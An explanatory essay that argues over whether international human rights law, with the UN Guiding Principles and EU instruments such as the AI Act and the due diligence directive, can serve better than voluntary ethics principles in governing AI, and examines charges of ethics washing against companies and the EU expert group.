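# Human rights law as an alternative to ethics principles for governing AI

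## Voluntary AI principles, human rights law and the duties of companies

Since about 2016, companies, governments and professional bodies have published artificial intelligence (AI) ethics principles, which are lists of values, such as fairness, transparency and privacy, that they say their AI will follow. Adopting these principles is voluntary, and no court enforces them as such. In 2018 several researchers and advocacy groups proposed basing AI governance on international human rights law, meaning the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and in later treaties, which bind the states that ratify them. Most of these writers wanted human rights to anchor or supplement the ethics principles, and the call to stop relying on ethics came later.

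Human rights treaties bind states, but companies build most AI, which complicates the comparison between voluntary principles and human rights law. The United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights connect human rights law to companies but are not law.

### The ethics principles and what the surveys counted

Jessica Fjeld, who led one of the two main surveys of AI principles, recalled hearing about "a new set of AI principles every other day" in early 2018. The same terms kept recurring, Fjeld said in the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), but it was hard to tell how similar the documents were.

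Early in 2018, Microsoft published six principles in a strategy called *The Future Computed*: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. It proposed that a committee of its own senior officials oversee them, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by van Veen and Cath (2018) for the New York research institute Data & Society. Google also released its principles in 2018. Under the first, quoted by the explanatory website AI Myths, Google itself judges whether the likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides", and goes ahead where it believes they do.

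The AI laboratory DeepMind also had a list, as did the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that helps set technology standards, which called its treatise *Ethically Aligned Design*. France and India also framed their national AI strategies in terms of ethics, in papers of more than 100 pages that barely mention human rights, according to Raso, Hilligoss and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights*.

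Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 documents setting out AI ethics principles, 88 percent of which had appeared after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together produced 34, while African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations. No value appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

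These totals overstate the agreement. Jobin and colleagues had to group related words to count them, and their heading "justice and fairness" includes equality, bias, diversity, accessibility and redress. Under each heading, they found large differences over what the value meant and how to put it into practice. In some documents, transparency meant publishing source code, while in others it meant telling people that AI was in use. Proposals for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profits, and technical solutions came mostly from the private sector.

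*Principled Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 survey by Fjeld and colleagues, compared 36 documents and identified eight shared themes. Five are close to the most common values in the 2019 count: transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. The other three are human control of the technology, responsible conduct by the professionals who build it, and the promotion of human values.

Of the 36 documents, 64 percent mention human rights, but a mention requires little commitment. Van Veen and Cath had complained in 2018 that references to human rights in the AI debate tended to be "tokenistic". Fjeld and colleagues thought a list of principles was unlikely to be more than "gently persuasive" without policies, laws and professional habits to support it.

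Lists of AI principles have kept multiplying. The watchdog group AlgorithmWatch had counted more than 160 by about 2020, and intergovernmental declarations have since added to them. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026), lists the recent ones: the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, the Seoul and Paris statements, and the non-binding New Delhi Declaration of 2026, which 88 countries and international organisations adopted. Floridi compares this growth to printing money, and argues that each new declaration has less influence on what anybody does if the capacity to enforce them doesn't grow too.

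Floridi objects to soft law that takes the place of binding rules. Soft law means international standards that states have endorsed but that no court enforces directly. Some of it prepares the way for binding rules. The European Union's data protection regulation grew out of decades of non-binding frameworks, and its AI Act drew on earlier ethics guidelines, which Floridi helped develop. To distinguish the two kinds, Floridi looks for a review clause, a stated path to a binding instrument, duties assigned to named actors, and some monitoring or reporting. By that test, the UNESCO, Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi texts mostly count as substitutes, and only the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) arguably pass. The test assesses a text's provisions but does not show whether governments or companies behaved differently afterwards, so the claim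 that influence has fallen still rests more on argument than on evidence.

### Whom human rights law binds, and when

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration on 10 December 1948, with 48 states in favour, none against and eight abstaining. The United Nations' *Fact Sheet No.2 (Rev.1), The International Bill of Human Rights* divides the Declaration's rights into civil and political rights, such as fair trial, privacy and free expression, and economic, social and cultural rights, such as work, social security and education. Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. However, as Raso and colleagues point out, Canada and many other governments hold that the UN Charter, which is binding, obliges states to observe the rights in the Declaration.

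In 1966 the UN General Assembly adopted two treaties that divide the Declaration's rights between them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers rights such as fair trial and privacy, while the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers rights such as work and education. Both entered into force in 1976, but they bind only the states that ratify or accede to them. This matters for AI because many large developers are American, and as of 2020 the United States had signed the economic covenant but not ratified it, according to Human Rights Careers' *What Is the International Bill of Human Rights*.

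The covenants also differ in timing. A state that joins the civil and political covenant must respect and ensure its rights at once. Under the economic covenant a state undertakes to realize the rights progressively, using the maximum of its available resources, since few countries could provide full health care or education overnight. It would be easy to read that as permission to wait. The committee that supervises the covenant rejected this reading in the United Nations' *General comment No. 3* (1990). Some duties fall due immediately:

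- The state must guarantee that people can exercise the rights without discrimination.
- It must begin taking deliberate and concrete steps within a reasonably short time.
- It must secure a minimum core of each right, such as essential food and primary health care. A state that pleads poverty has to show that it used every resource it had to meet that minimum.

Suppose a welfare ministry introduces software to decide who receives benefits. Limited resources may excuse modest benefits, but not software that rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often than those from another without good reason.

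An optional protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee about a state that has accepted the protocol, once they have exhausted the remedies available in that country. The state then has six months to explain itself, and the committee sends its views to both sides. Individuals cannot use this procedure to complain about a software company.

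### The UN Guiding Principles

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) came out of six years of work by John Ruggie, a professor whom the UN had appointed as its special representative on the subject. The document contains 31 principles with commentary, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed it in June 2011. The principles apply to all states and to all companies, whatever their size or sector, and have three parts: the state's duty to protect human rights, the company's responsibility to respect them, and access to remedy.

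Under the duty to protect, states must take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuses by companies within their territory or jurisdiction. This is a standard of conduct, so a state does not break international law merely because a company in its territory harmed someone, but it may do so if it failed to take reasonable measures beforehand or to act afterwards. Those measures include enforcing existing laws, such as those on discrimination and privacy. A state keeps its own obligations when it contracts out a public service. As of 2011, international law did not generally require states to regulate their companies' activities abroad, which is a considerable gap for AI systems that can be sold anywhere.

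Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means they should avoid infringing people's rights and address any harm in which they are involved. This responsibility applies even where the local government is unwilling or unable to protect people, and it goes beyond compliance with national law. Good works elsewhere do not make up for a failure to respect rights, so a firm that discriminates in recruitment cannot offset this by donating software to schools.

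How much a company should do depends on how it is involved. In a hypothetical case, a software vendor trains a hiring tool on old personnel records from retailers that promoted few women, and the tool learns to mark down applicants with career breaks. A supermarket chain buys the tool and automatically rejects everyone below a certain score. A cloud company rents the vendor the servers that run the tool.

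The supermarket chain *causes* the harm, because its own decisions shut women out of jobs. It should stop, and it should provide or cooperate in a remedy, perhaps by reopening the rejected applications. The vendor *contributes* to the harm, because its training data and design led to the rejections, although it did not reject anybody itself. It should end its contribution by fixing or withdrawing the tool, use whatever leverage it has over the chain to reduce the remaining harm, and take part in the remedy.

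The cloud company is only *directly linked* to the harm, through its business relationship with the vendor, but it should still try to prevent or mitigate it. It should use any leverage it has, meaning any ability to change what the wrongdoer does. If it has none, it should try to gain some, for instance by acting with other suppliers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing whether leaving would hurt people. It does not have to provide the remedy, although it may choose to help.

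A small change in the facts can move a company from one category to another. If the cloud company's engineers had helped tune the scoring model, the company would probably have been a contributor. Omissions count as well as actions, so a vendor that never tested its product cannot use its inaction as a defence. Companies are expected to provide remedy only for harm they cause or contribute to, which gives a company some way up a long supply chain an obvious reason to describe itself as merely linked.

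To know where it stands, a company needs human rights due diligence, the continuing process by which it identifies, prevents, tracks and reports its effects on human rights. Before that comes a public policy commitment, approved at the most senior level. The process itself has four stages:

1. *Assess* actual and potential harms, drawing on human rights expertise and on consultation with the people who may be affected. The hiring vendor would start before launch and ask, among others, women returning to work.
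2. *Integrate and act* on the findings. Someone with authority and a budget has to be responsible for the fix.
3. *Track* whether the response worked, using indicators and feedback from inside and outside the company. Here that could mean comparing rejection rates for men and women over time.
4. *Communicate* what the company did, in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether it was adequate. Where severe harm is a risk, the company should report formally.

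In human rights due diligence, a company looks for risks to other people, whereas ordinary corporate risk management covers risks to the company itself. The company repeats the process as its products and markets change. If it cannot address every harm at once, it should begin with the most severe, judged by how grave they are, how many people they affect and whether they can be put right.

**Access to remedy.** Remedy is what a person whose rights were harmed can obtain, such as an apology, compensation or a court order. States should ensure that their courts can hear such cases, and should lower barriers like legal costs and the lack of class actions. States should also offer non-judicial routes such as ombudsman offices, and companies should run or join complaint procedures. These procedures should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, transparent and fair to the weaker party, and their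 outcomes should accord with human rights. Companies should consult the intended users about the design of the procedures and learn from the results. The procedures must not prevent people from going to court. The rejected applicants in the example face an earlier obstacle, since they may never find out that a tool scored them.

The Guiding Principles are soft law. By their own terms they create no new obligations in international law, and the United Nations repeated in a later guide for companies that they "do not by themselves constitute a legally binding document". Their three parts differ in legal backing. The state's duty to protect restates obligations that states already have under human rights law. The company's responsibility to respect is a standard of expected conduct, which courts can enforce only to the extent that national law contains a matching rule. Raso and colleagues write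 of businesses having responsibilities "under international law", which is somewhat stronger than the 2011 text supports. One of the main disputes about the 2018 proposals is whether the weak legal force of the company's responsibility defeats the case against voluntary ethics principles.

### Spring 2018

Human rights organisations began working on AI fairly late. Amnesty International started an AI initiative in 2017. On 26 and 27 April 2018, Mark Latonero held a workshop on AI and human rights at Data & Society, where he was a researcher. Participants from large technology companies, civil society, universities, governments and international organisations discussed why human rights were relevant to the AI debate.

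In their post of 14 May, van Veen and Cath set out several reasons people working on AI had to doubt human rights law as a way to govern it. Domestic criminal law and safety rules might be enough, human rights norms might be too vague for a technical field, the courts might be too slow, and inequality and poverty might be matters for states. They thought human rights had a clearer meaning than words like "fairness", but conceded that UN human rights bodies had so far given AI little sustained attention and that the charge of offering little guidance was therefore valid.

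Two days later, on 16 May, Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now opened their Toronto Declaration for signature. It covers the rights to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning, in which a system learns patterns from data. It calls for effective remedies for everyone whom such systems harm. Like Microsoft's principles, the declaration is not binding, but the rights it invokes already bind states. Longer reports from the Berkman Klein Center, Latonero and Access Now followed before the end of the year. The 84 sets of ethics guidelines that Jobin and colleagues compiled in 2019 include both the Toronto Declaration and Latonero's report.

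## The argument for human rights law, premise by premise

Writers who want human rights law to govern AI have defended three theses. The mildest is that human rights should supplement ethics principles. A stronger one is that human rights should set the minimum for every AI system, with ethics principles adding further requirements. The most ambitious is that human rights should replace ethics as the basis of governance. Human rights law only has to add something useful to serve as a supplement, but it has to be clear enough to apply if it sets the minimum. To replace ethics, it would also have to cover everything that ethics principles now cover. The main texts of 2018 defend only the first two theses.

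### What the 2018 texts proposed

In a report published by the Berkman Klein Center in September 2018, Raso and colleagues wrote that the debate on AI ethics "should expand" to consider human rights. They looked at AI in criminal justice, credit scoring, medical diagnosis, content moderation, recruitment and essay marking, and concluded that it already affected the full range of human rights, privacy most of all. They argued that public policy should at a minimum ensure that everyone who builds AI carries out human rights due diligence. They left the large question of how to share the gains and losses from AI, including lost jobs, to democratic politics. Three of them put the case more strongly in a companion article, which said that human rights deserve "pride of place" among the guides for AI but still left a role for ethics (Berkman Klein Center, *It's not enough AI be ethical, it must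 also be rights respecting*, 2018).

Latonero (2018) wrote in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, published by Data & Society that October, that human rights can serve as a "North Star" for AI. The summary, which the law blog barnoldlaw (2018) reprinted in *AI and Human Rights*, applies the idea to non-discrimination, equality, political participation, privacy and freedom of expression. Latonero's claim is close to the minimum thesis, since he says AI should "at the very least" avoid harming the values that human rights express. He asked companies to conduct human rights impact assessments throughout the life of a system, and governments to write their duty to protect rights into AI policy. Lawyers and engineers would have to work together on product design, because human rights were not written as technical specifications. He also conceded that human rights cannot address every present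 or unforeseen concern about AI.

Access Now's report of the same year, *Human Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (lead author Lindsey Andersen), described ethics as "complementary". It gave the example of a company that promises to avoid reinforcing social bias. The right to non-discrimination can define what the promise means, and human rights institutions can offer a remedy if the company breaks it. Its recommendations covered data protection law, safeguards for government and private uses of AI, and more research.

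Access Now became more critical of ethics over the following years. In April 2019, it responded to the ethics guidelines of an expert group appointed by the European Commission by writing that such guidelines could "only be a first step". Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI* still holds that ethics and human rights reinforce each other, but it places open-ended ethical reflection after a developer has met every legal and human rights requirement. Access Now feared that too much attention to ethics would distract from the goal of enforceable law. In 2020 it left the Partnership on AI, a forum founded by technology companies. By 2024, in *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, it called the guidelines of 2018 "toothless" and recalled that it had wanted enforceable instruments even then. Access Now's 2018 report did recommend legislation, but it also said that ethics helps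 developers set boundaries for themselves.

Other publications take different positions on how human rights should relate to ethics. ARTICLE 19's *Governance with teeth* (2019) has a subtitle about how human rights can "strengthen" ethics initiatives. Kate Jones, in a 2023 Chatham House paper, treats human rights as the baseline to which companies may add ethical commitments. Saslow and Lorenz (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights*, wanted to centre the debate on human rights "rather than simply ethics". Fukuda-Parr and Gibbons (2021), in *Emerging Consensus on 'Ethical AI'*, state the replacement thesis most plainly, rejecting a framework based on ethics because the concept is open-ended.

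All three theses draw on the same four premises.

### Premise 1: human rights have agreed and specific content

A company that promises "fairness" can largely decide what that requires. OpenGlobalRights' *Why do emerging AI guidelines emphasize "ethics" over human rights?* points out that human rights law, by contrast, has settled tests for restricting a right such as privacy. The restriction must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. Some rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no restriction.

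Suppose a city's police want to scan faces in a shopping street. Under human rights law, they would have to identify a law that permits the scanning and name an aim, such as finding violent suspects. They would also have to show that less intrusive methods would not work and that the likely arrests justify scanning thousands of passers-by. If the police had only promised to use facial recognition fairly, they might face the same questions but would not have to answer them.

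Fukuda-Parr and Gibbons assessed AI ethics guidelines against human rights standards. They picked 15 guidelines that looked strongest on human rights and global health, and judged them on equality, participation, accountability and privacy. About half had a basis in international human rights law and included the key principles. The guidelines based on ethics were particularly weak on accountability. They tended to offer transparency instead, and did not address enforcement or public participation. Fukuda-Parr and Gibbons concluded that these documents mention human rights as a rhetorical device, and that companies and other interest groups are gradually changing what the term means.

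The study chose the most promising documents, so guidelines in general are probably weaker than its sample. However, any document written around other values was likely to score badly when judged against human rights. The study does show that human rights are specific enough to use as a checklist. It compares texts, so it cannot show that the better guidelines led to better conduct.

The main objection is that nobody has settled how this body of law applies to AI. *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (Lane, 2022) examined 99 laws, guidelines and strategies that bear on AI. At the time, no human rights treaty mentioned AI, and there were no international judgments on it. National and regional courts had begun to apply the right to privacy, for example in a Dutch case about software that profiled people in the welfare system. But the binding rules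 dealt almost entirely with privacy and data protection rather than rights such as health, education and food. Lane also found that regional documents based on ethics often gave developers clearer guidance than those based on human rights.

Lane still prefers a human rights approach, because states have agreed on the standards and the law gives guidance on balancing them. She suggests that human rights law borrow practical details from the ethics documents, such as auditing and staff training. Jones adds that courts have adapted human rights law to new technology before, as when the European Court of Human Rights developed tests for the bulk interception of online communications. These are good replies in defense of the supplement and minimum theses, but they do little to support the replacement thesis, because a framework that has to borrow from ethics documents cannot easily replace them.

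Rights can also conflict. United Nations University's *AI Global Governance Human Rights and AI Ethics* uses the example of medical AI, where patients want both privacy and better diagnosis. Under human rights law, utilitarianism and Kantian ethics alike, a hospital that can provide both should do so. The two conflict when developing a diagnostic tool quickly means using patient records in ways that would normally violate privacy.

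Jones replies that human rights law is good at weighing rights against each other, thanks to decades of case law. In the hospital case, the necessity test would rule out using named records if anonymous ones were enough. If they were not, someone would still have to decide how much loss of privacy an earlier diagnosis justifies, and reasonable judges could disagree. There is already a disagreement of this kind over facial recognition, which many campaign groups say violates human rights law altogether, while Jones thinks the law permits it with proper limits and a good security reason. Human rights law narrows the dispute and requires both sides to give reasons, which is more than most ethics principles do, but it does not always produce one answer.

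### Premise 2: human rights have worldwide legitimacy

Every state has joined at least some of the core human rights treaties, and every UN member takes part in periodic reviews of its record. No set of AI ethics principles has comparable standing. Jones argues that a replacement for human rights law would be hard to negotiate. People in the 1940s broadly supported the idea of human rights without agreeing on what it meant, and producing the Universal Declaration and the two covenants took worldwide consultation and political compromise. AI ethics is now in a similar position, and relations between the major powers are poor.

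Yet most discussions of AI governance leave human rights out. Of the sets of AI principles that mention human rights at all, only about 15 percent use them as a framework, according to Jones, who puts part of the neglect down to nine "myths". Several concern whether human rights are acceptable to the people who would have to apply them:

- *Ethics is enough.* Jones answers that ethics is a branch of philosophy with many competing versions, so companies do not know what it requires and the public does not know what to expect. She wants both, with neither standing in for the other.
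- *Human rights prevent innovation.* They forbid only certain egregious activities, in her view, and a shared minimum protects careful companies from competitors with lower standards.
- *Human rights are complex and expensive.* A company that takes ethics seriously has to pay for advice as well.
- *Human rights bring legal risk.* Liability depends on what the law says and not on whether a company has thought about human rights. Thinking about them early should reduce the number of claims.

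The answer on innovation is an argument about incentives, and evidence from companies that had tried the approach would make it more persuasive. The answer on legal risk is stronger, though a company's lawyers may still worry that a written assessment of possible harms will be used against the company in court.

The philosopher Mathias Risse raises a more serious challenge in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*. He argues that for regulation to serve human rights, a jurisdiction needs all three of the following: the power to enforce rules on the main AI developers and users, a large share of the technology, and a commitment to rights that neither the state nor the market can override. China, the United States and the European Union each have at most two.

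China has enforcement power and technology, but its data protection laws give way to national security and social stability, which in practice means the Communist Party's control. The United States has the most advanced AI industry but no comprehensive federal privacy law. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's main executive order on AI within days of taking office in January 2025. The EU has the strongest commitment to rights, but companies elsewhere build most of the leading models. Risse thinks each could in principle meet all three conditions, though reform would be difficult.

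The treaty record supports some of this pessimism. China has ratified the economic covenant but not the civil and political one, and the United States has done the reverse. So the two countries where companies build most advanced AI have each declined to be bound by half of the rights in the Universal Declaration. The UN General Assembly has adopted two resolutions recognising that AI affects human rights, one led by the United States and one by China, but both exclude military uses, as Access Now notes.

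Jones acknowledges that states increasingly contest the universality of human rights, but a narrower version of her argument still holds. Governments that ignore human rights treaties are unlikely to follow ethics principles any better, so Risse's objection gives no reason to prefer ethics. Formal acceptance of these treaties does not make a government comply, but it gives critics inside and outside the country a standard that the government has already endorsed.

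### Premise 3: human rights law assigns duties to companies

In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence on human rights*, Raso told Harvard Law School that the UN Guiding Principles define private obligations to respect human rights "regardless of national law". Andersen wrote that respect for human rights "is required of both governments and companies alike". If so, human rights law has a clear advantage over ethics principles, which a company can write, revise or drop.

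However, the Guiding Principles are soft law, so a critic could say they are as voluntary as Microsoft's or Google's principles. Lane adds that they give AI developers limited practical help because they address companies of every kind.

The two still differ in that the Guiding Principles are a single UN text for every company, so a company cannot pick an easier version. This makes the standard harder to change, but companies can ignore it just as easily. Defenders therefore also reply that national and regional laws can turn the responsibility to respect human rights into a binding duty. Three recent European instruments show how far this has happened.

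Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe the people it is likely to affect, the possible harms, the arrangements for human oversight, and what they will do if those harms occur. The duty covers public bodies such as welfare ministries, private companies that provide public services, and banks and other companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A supermarket chain that used AI to reject job applicants would not have to carry out an assessment, although other parts of the Act regulate hiring software and oblige its vendor to manage risks to fundamental rights.

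This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation of 8 July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed it. The rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services now apply from 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The assessments survived pressure to weaken or remove them, according to *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. EDRi still worries that organisations may refer to their existing data protection assessments instead of doing new work. A bank that did so might check carefully how it stored applicants' data without checking whether its model refused loans to one ethnic group more often than to others.

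**The EU due diligence directive.** This law comes closest to making the Guiding Principles binding, because it requires large companies in any industry to identify and address harm to human rights. When it was still a proposal, Jones expected it to be "transformative". The EU adopted it in 2024 for companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. In December 2025 the Parliament and the Council agreed to raise the thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, and to drop a common EU rule on civil liability that would have helped victims sue. The changes became law in early 2026, and companies have until July 2029 to comply. The directive also covers foreign companies with high turnover in the EU, so it will probably still apply to the largest American technology companies, but it will not apply to most specialist AI vendors.

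**The Council of Europe convention.** In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened for signature a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This partly answers Lane's complaint that no treaty mentioned AI. The treaty binds the states that ratify it but places no direct duties on companies. Each state can either apply the treaty's obligations to private companies or address the risks they create through "other appropriate measures". The treaty also has broad exemptions for national security and defence. Access Now thinks the exceptions in this treaty and in the AI Act "make a mockery" of their claim to promote human rights. It points out that Israel signed the treaty while using AI to select targets in Gaza.

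The reply is right that laws can bind companies, but as of December 2026 neither EU duty applies yet, and lawmakers have narrowed one and delayed both. Legislators can also turn ethics principles into law, as they partly did in the AI Act. Human rights law adds the state's duty to protect, which binds the legislators themselves. In 2020 the UN committee on economic, social and cultural rights said that states should impose human rights due diligence on private actors in this field. Governments have not promised to turn ethics codes into law, but they may be breaching a treaty if they leave people unprotected against discriminatory software.

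### Premise 4: human rights law provides accountability and remedy

A breach of human rights can lead to a case in a national or regional court, a complaint to a UN body, or pressure from other states, whereas courts do not make a company pay compensation for breaking its own ethics principles. Jones considers these mechanisms one of the main things ethics lacks compared with human rights law. Andersen adds that even where national law is weak, a reputation for violating human rights is damaging, so campaigners can have some effect by naming those responsible.

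### More general AI

The four premises mostly concern AI that makes particular decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. Raso and colleagues studied only systems in use or close to it, which excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task as well as a human. Andersen reported that researchers thought AGI was at least decades away, and Donahoe and Metzger, writing in 2019, said it might never exist. In 2024 Access Now complained that "science fiction risks" were taking attention away from harms such as surveillance. These were reasonable grounds for setting priorities in 2018, when most AI systems did a single task, but they are weaker now that companies sell general-purpose models that can do many.

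In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022), Ondrej Bajgar and Jan Horenovsky tried to apply human rights to such systems. Negative rights require others not to do something, such as kill or enslave a person. Bajgar and Horenovsky argue that AI which acts independently in new situations will need general principles for recognising and avoiding harm. The principles must be widely accepted if states are to base regulation on them, and specific enough for engineers to build into a system. Bajgar and Horenovsky think negative rights could meet both conditions.

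Negative rights are attractive partly because they rarely conflict. A system that does nothing usually respects everyone's right not to be killed, whereas no system can give everyone health care at once. But an AI system that controls a ventilator could kill the patient by stopping, so its designers would still have to specify when an omission counts as a violation.

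## What ethics washing means and when the charge holds

Critics of voluntary AI principles often accuse the companies behind them of ethics washing, which means talking about ethics to look responsible or prevent regulation without changing their conduct. Some conclude that AI governance should rest on human rights law instead. That argument works only if the accusation is true in important cases and human rights law is harder to abuse in the same way.

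### What the term covers

In slides for the European Parliament, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019) defined ethics washing more narrowly, as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Both definitions include a purpose. A company that publishes a vague code may just have written a bad one, so an accuser needs some evidence of what the company was trying to achieve.

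Ethics shopping means choosing the set of principles that constrains one's conduct least. A company that sells software for reading employees' emotions might adopt a code that covers privacy and accuracy but not workplace monitoring. It could then keep every promise in the code without changing what it does. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, used the same term in 2018 for moving AI development or use to regions with lower ethical standards.

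Sincere principles can also fail. *The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers told software engineering students and professional developers to consider a large computing association's code of ethics. This made no discernible difference compared with a control group. In a separate study of five companies developing AI, everyone interviewed called ethics important but said their development work took no account of it. These results show that principles can have little effect, but they are not evidence that anyone meant to mislead the public.

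The charge of ethics washing applies to published codes and debates, not to ethics as a field of inquiry. Whether a school should scan its pupils' faces at all is an ethical question worth asking even if the company selling the cameras has published a misleading code.

### Wagner's six criteria

In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) argued that companies and governments had begun to treat ethics as an easy alternative to regulation. He described a conference panel at which a member of DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. The panellist blamed the British government for a recent scandal in which DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis.

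Wagner also criticised the European Commission's plan to base AI ethics guidelines on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, so he asked why the Commission did not simply call for its implementation. Rewriting the rights as ethical guidance turned them into what he called "potential fundamental rights", which nobody could enforce in court. He expected the Commission to act only after frequent and public violations.

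He did not want to abandon ethics. He proposed six minimum criteria for taking a process seriously, whether it starts from ethics or from human rights:

1. All relevant stakeholders take part early and regularly, including people outside the organisation.
2. An independent outside body, which need not be a public one, can oversee the process.
3. The organisation is open about how and why it made its decisions.
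4. It keeps a stable list of standards and can justify choosing those values over others.
5. Ethics does not substitute for fundamental rights or human rights.
6. The organisation states how its commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

These criteria are for assessing how a process works and give little evidence of why somebody set it up. A company could meet several of them cynically or miss most of them despite good intentions. Proving ethics washing therefore requires separate evidence of intent, beyond showing that a standard had a weak effect on conduct or that its author could revoke it at will.

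### The EU expert group

52 experts worked for nine months on the European Commission's guidelines, which appeared in April 2019. Klöver and Fanta interviewed several of them in *No red lines*. Half the group represented industry, with 23 members from companies such as Google, Airbus and IBM, and three from lobbying associations. Only four members were ethics experts.

Metzinger was one of the four. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had to draft red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, they proposed ruling out the scoring of citizens, automated facial identification, AI systems that operate in disguise, and research on autonomous weapons.

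According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, another member, said the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment, had made sure the term was deleted. The published guidelines discuss "tensions" between principles, which developers should weigh and document.

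At least one cut followed pressure from academics rather than industry. The draft's section on long-term risks, such as AI that develops consciousness or escapes human control, shrank to a footnote after Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group.

The guidelines do fairly well on some of Wagner's criteria. The group consulted the public on a draft, included ten consumer and civil rights organisations, and took its values from fundamental rights. It did badly on openness, since outsiders only learned how the red lines had disappeared because members talked to journalists. There was no outside oversight, and a company that ignored the guidelines faced no legal consequences.

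The two members' accounts are reasonable evidence that industry representatives wanted a text that ruled nothing out, which is different from wanting guidelines in order to prevent a law. The better evidence that they wanted to prevent a law is that Digitaleurope saw little need for stricter laws, and that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018. Klöver and Fanta point out that the delay suited the companies, but they also report that the group paused the discussion because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines.

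The EU still passed the AI Act in 2024, which bans social scoring and restricts live facial recognition by police, so parts of two deleted red lines are now law. The case therefore shows that industry members had some intent to weaken the text and that the guidelines had no force of their own, but it does not show a successful attempt to avoid regulation. In extracts published as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud", but also the best document in the world on the subject.

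### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

When Access Now left the Partnership on AI in October 2020, it had been a member for about a year, alongside technology companies, universities and other civil society groups. In its resignation letter, Access Now gave three main reasons:

- Civil society had a shrinking role in the Partnership.
- Access Now had not found that the Partnership changed the attitude of member companies, or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically.
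- Members disagreed so widely that the Partnership's publications were of little use to Access Now. It wanted human rights impact assessments and red lines, "rather than an ethics, risk-based, or sandboxing approach". Sandboxing means letting companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, often with relaxed rules.

Access Now was also campaigning for a complete ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. It did not expect a forum that included the companies to support one.

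By Wagner's criteria, Access Now's complaint is mainly about participation. Civil society groups had seats in the Partnership but, in Access Now's experience, little influence. The letter is evidence that the Partnership had little effect, but it comes from one member with its own policy goals. Access Now accused nobody of bad faith and thanked the Partnership for a good learning experience.

Munn cites a stronger criticism from the researcher Rodrigo Ochigame, who found that the Partnership's recommendations "aligned consistently with the corporate agenda". This would be expected if companies had set up the Partnership to head off regulation, but a forum that needs its corporate members' agreement would probably make similar recommendations even if everyone in it were sincere.

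### Google's promise and its revision

In April 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage. Dozens resigned the following month, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). Google said it would not renew the contract, and within days it published its AI principles, according to *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* (Associated Press, CBS News).

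Google's (2018) principles included a list of applications the company would not pursue. In February 2025, it replaced them with its *AI Principles*, which contain no such list.

| Subject | 2018 text | Text since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No weapons, and no other technology whose principal purpose is to injure people | No mention |
| Surveillance | No technology for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No mention |
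| Human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights | Oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" user goals, social responsibility and the same principles |

Google's 2018 list of excluded AI uses was narrower than many people remember. It ruled out only surveillance that broke international norms, although Human Rights Watch's *Tech Giant Backtracks on Its Own Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as excluding AI whose primary purpose is surveillance. General-purpose tools could also fall outside the weapons clause, even if an army bought them. While the list applied, Google was supplying AI tools to Israel's military under a contract called Project Nimbus.

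The revision was still a large change. Human rights used to be a reason to refuse a project, but now they appear in the same sentence as the user's goals, with no order of priority. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) calls the new reference "almost meaningless".

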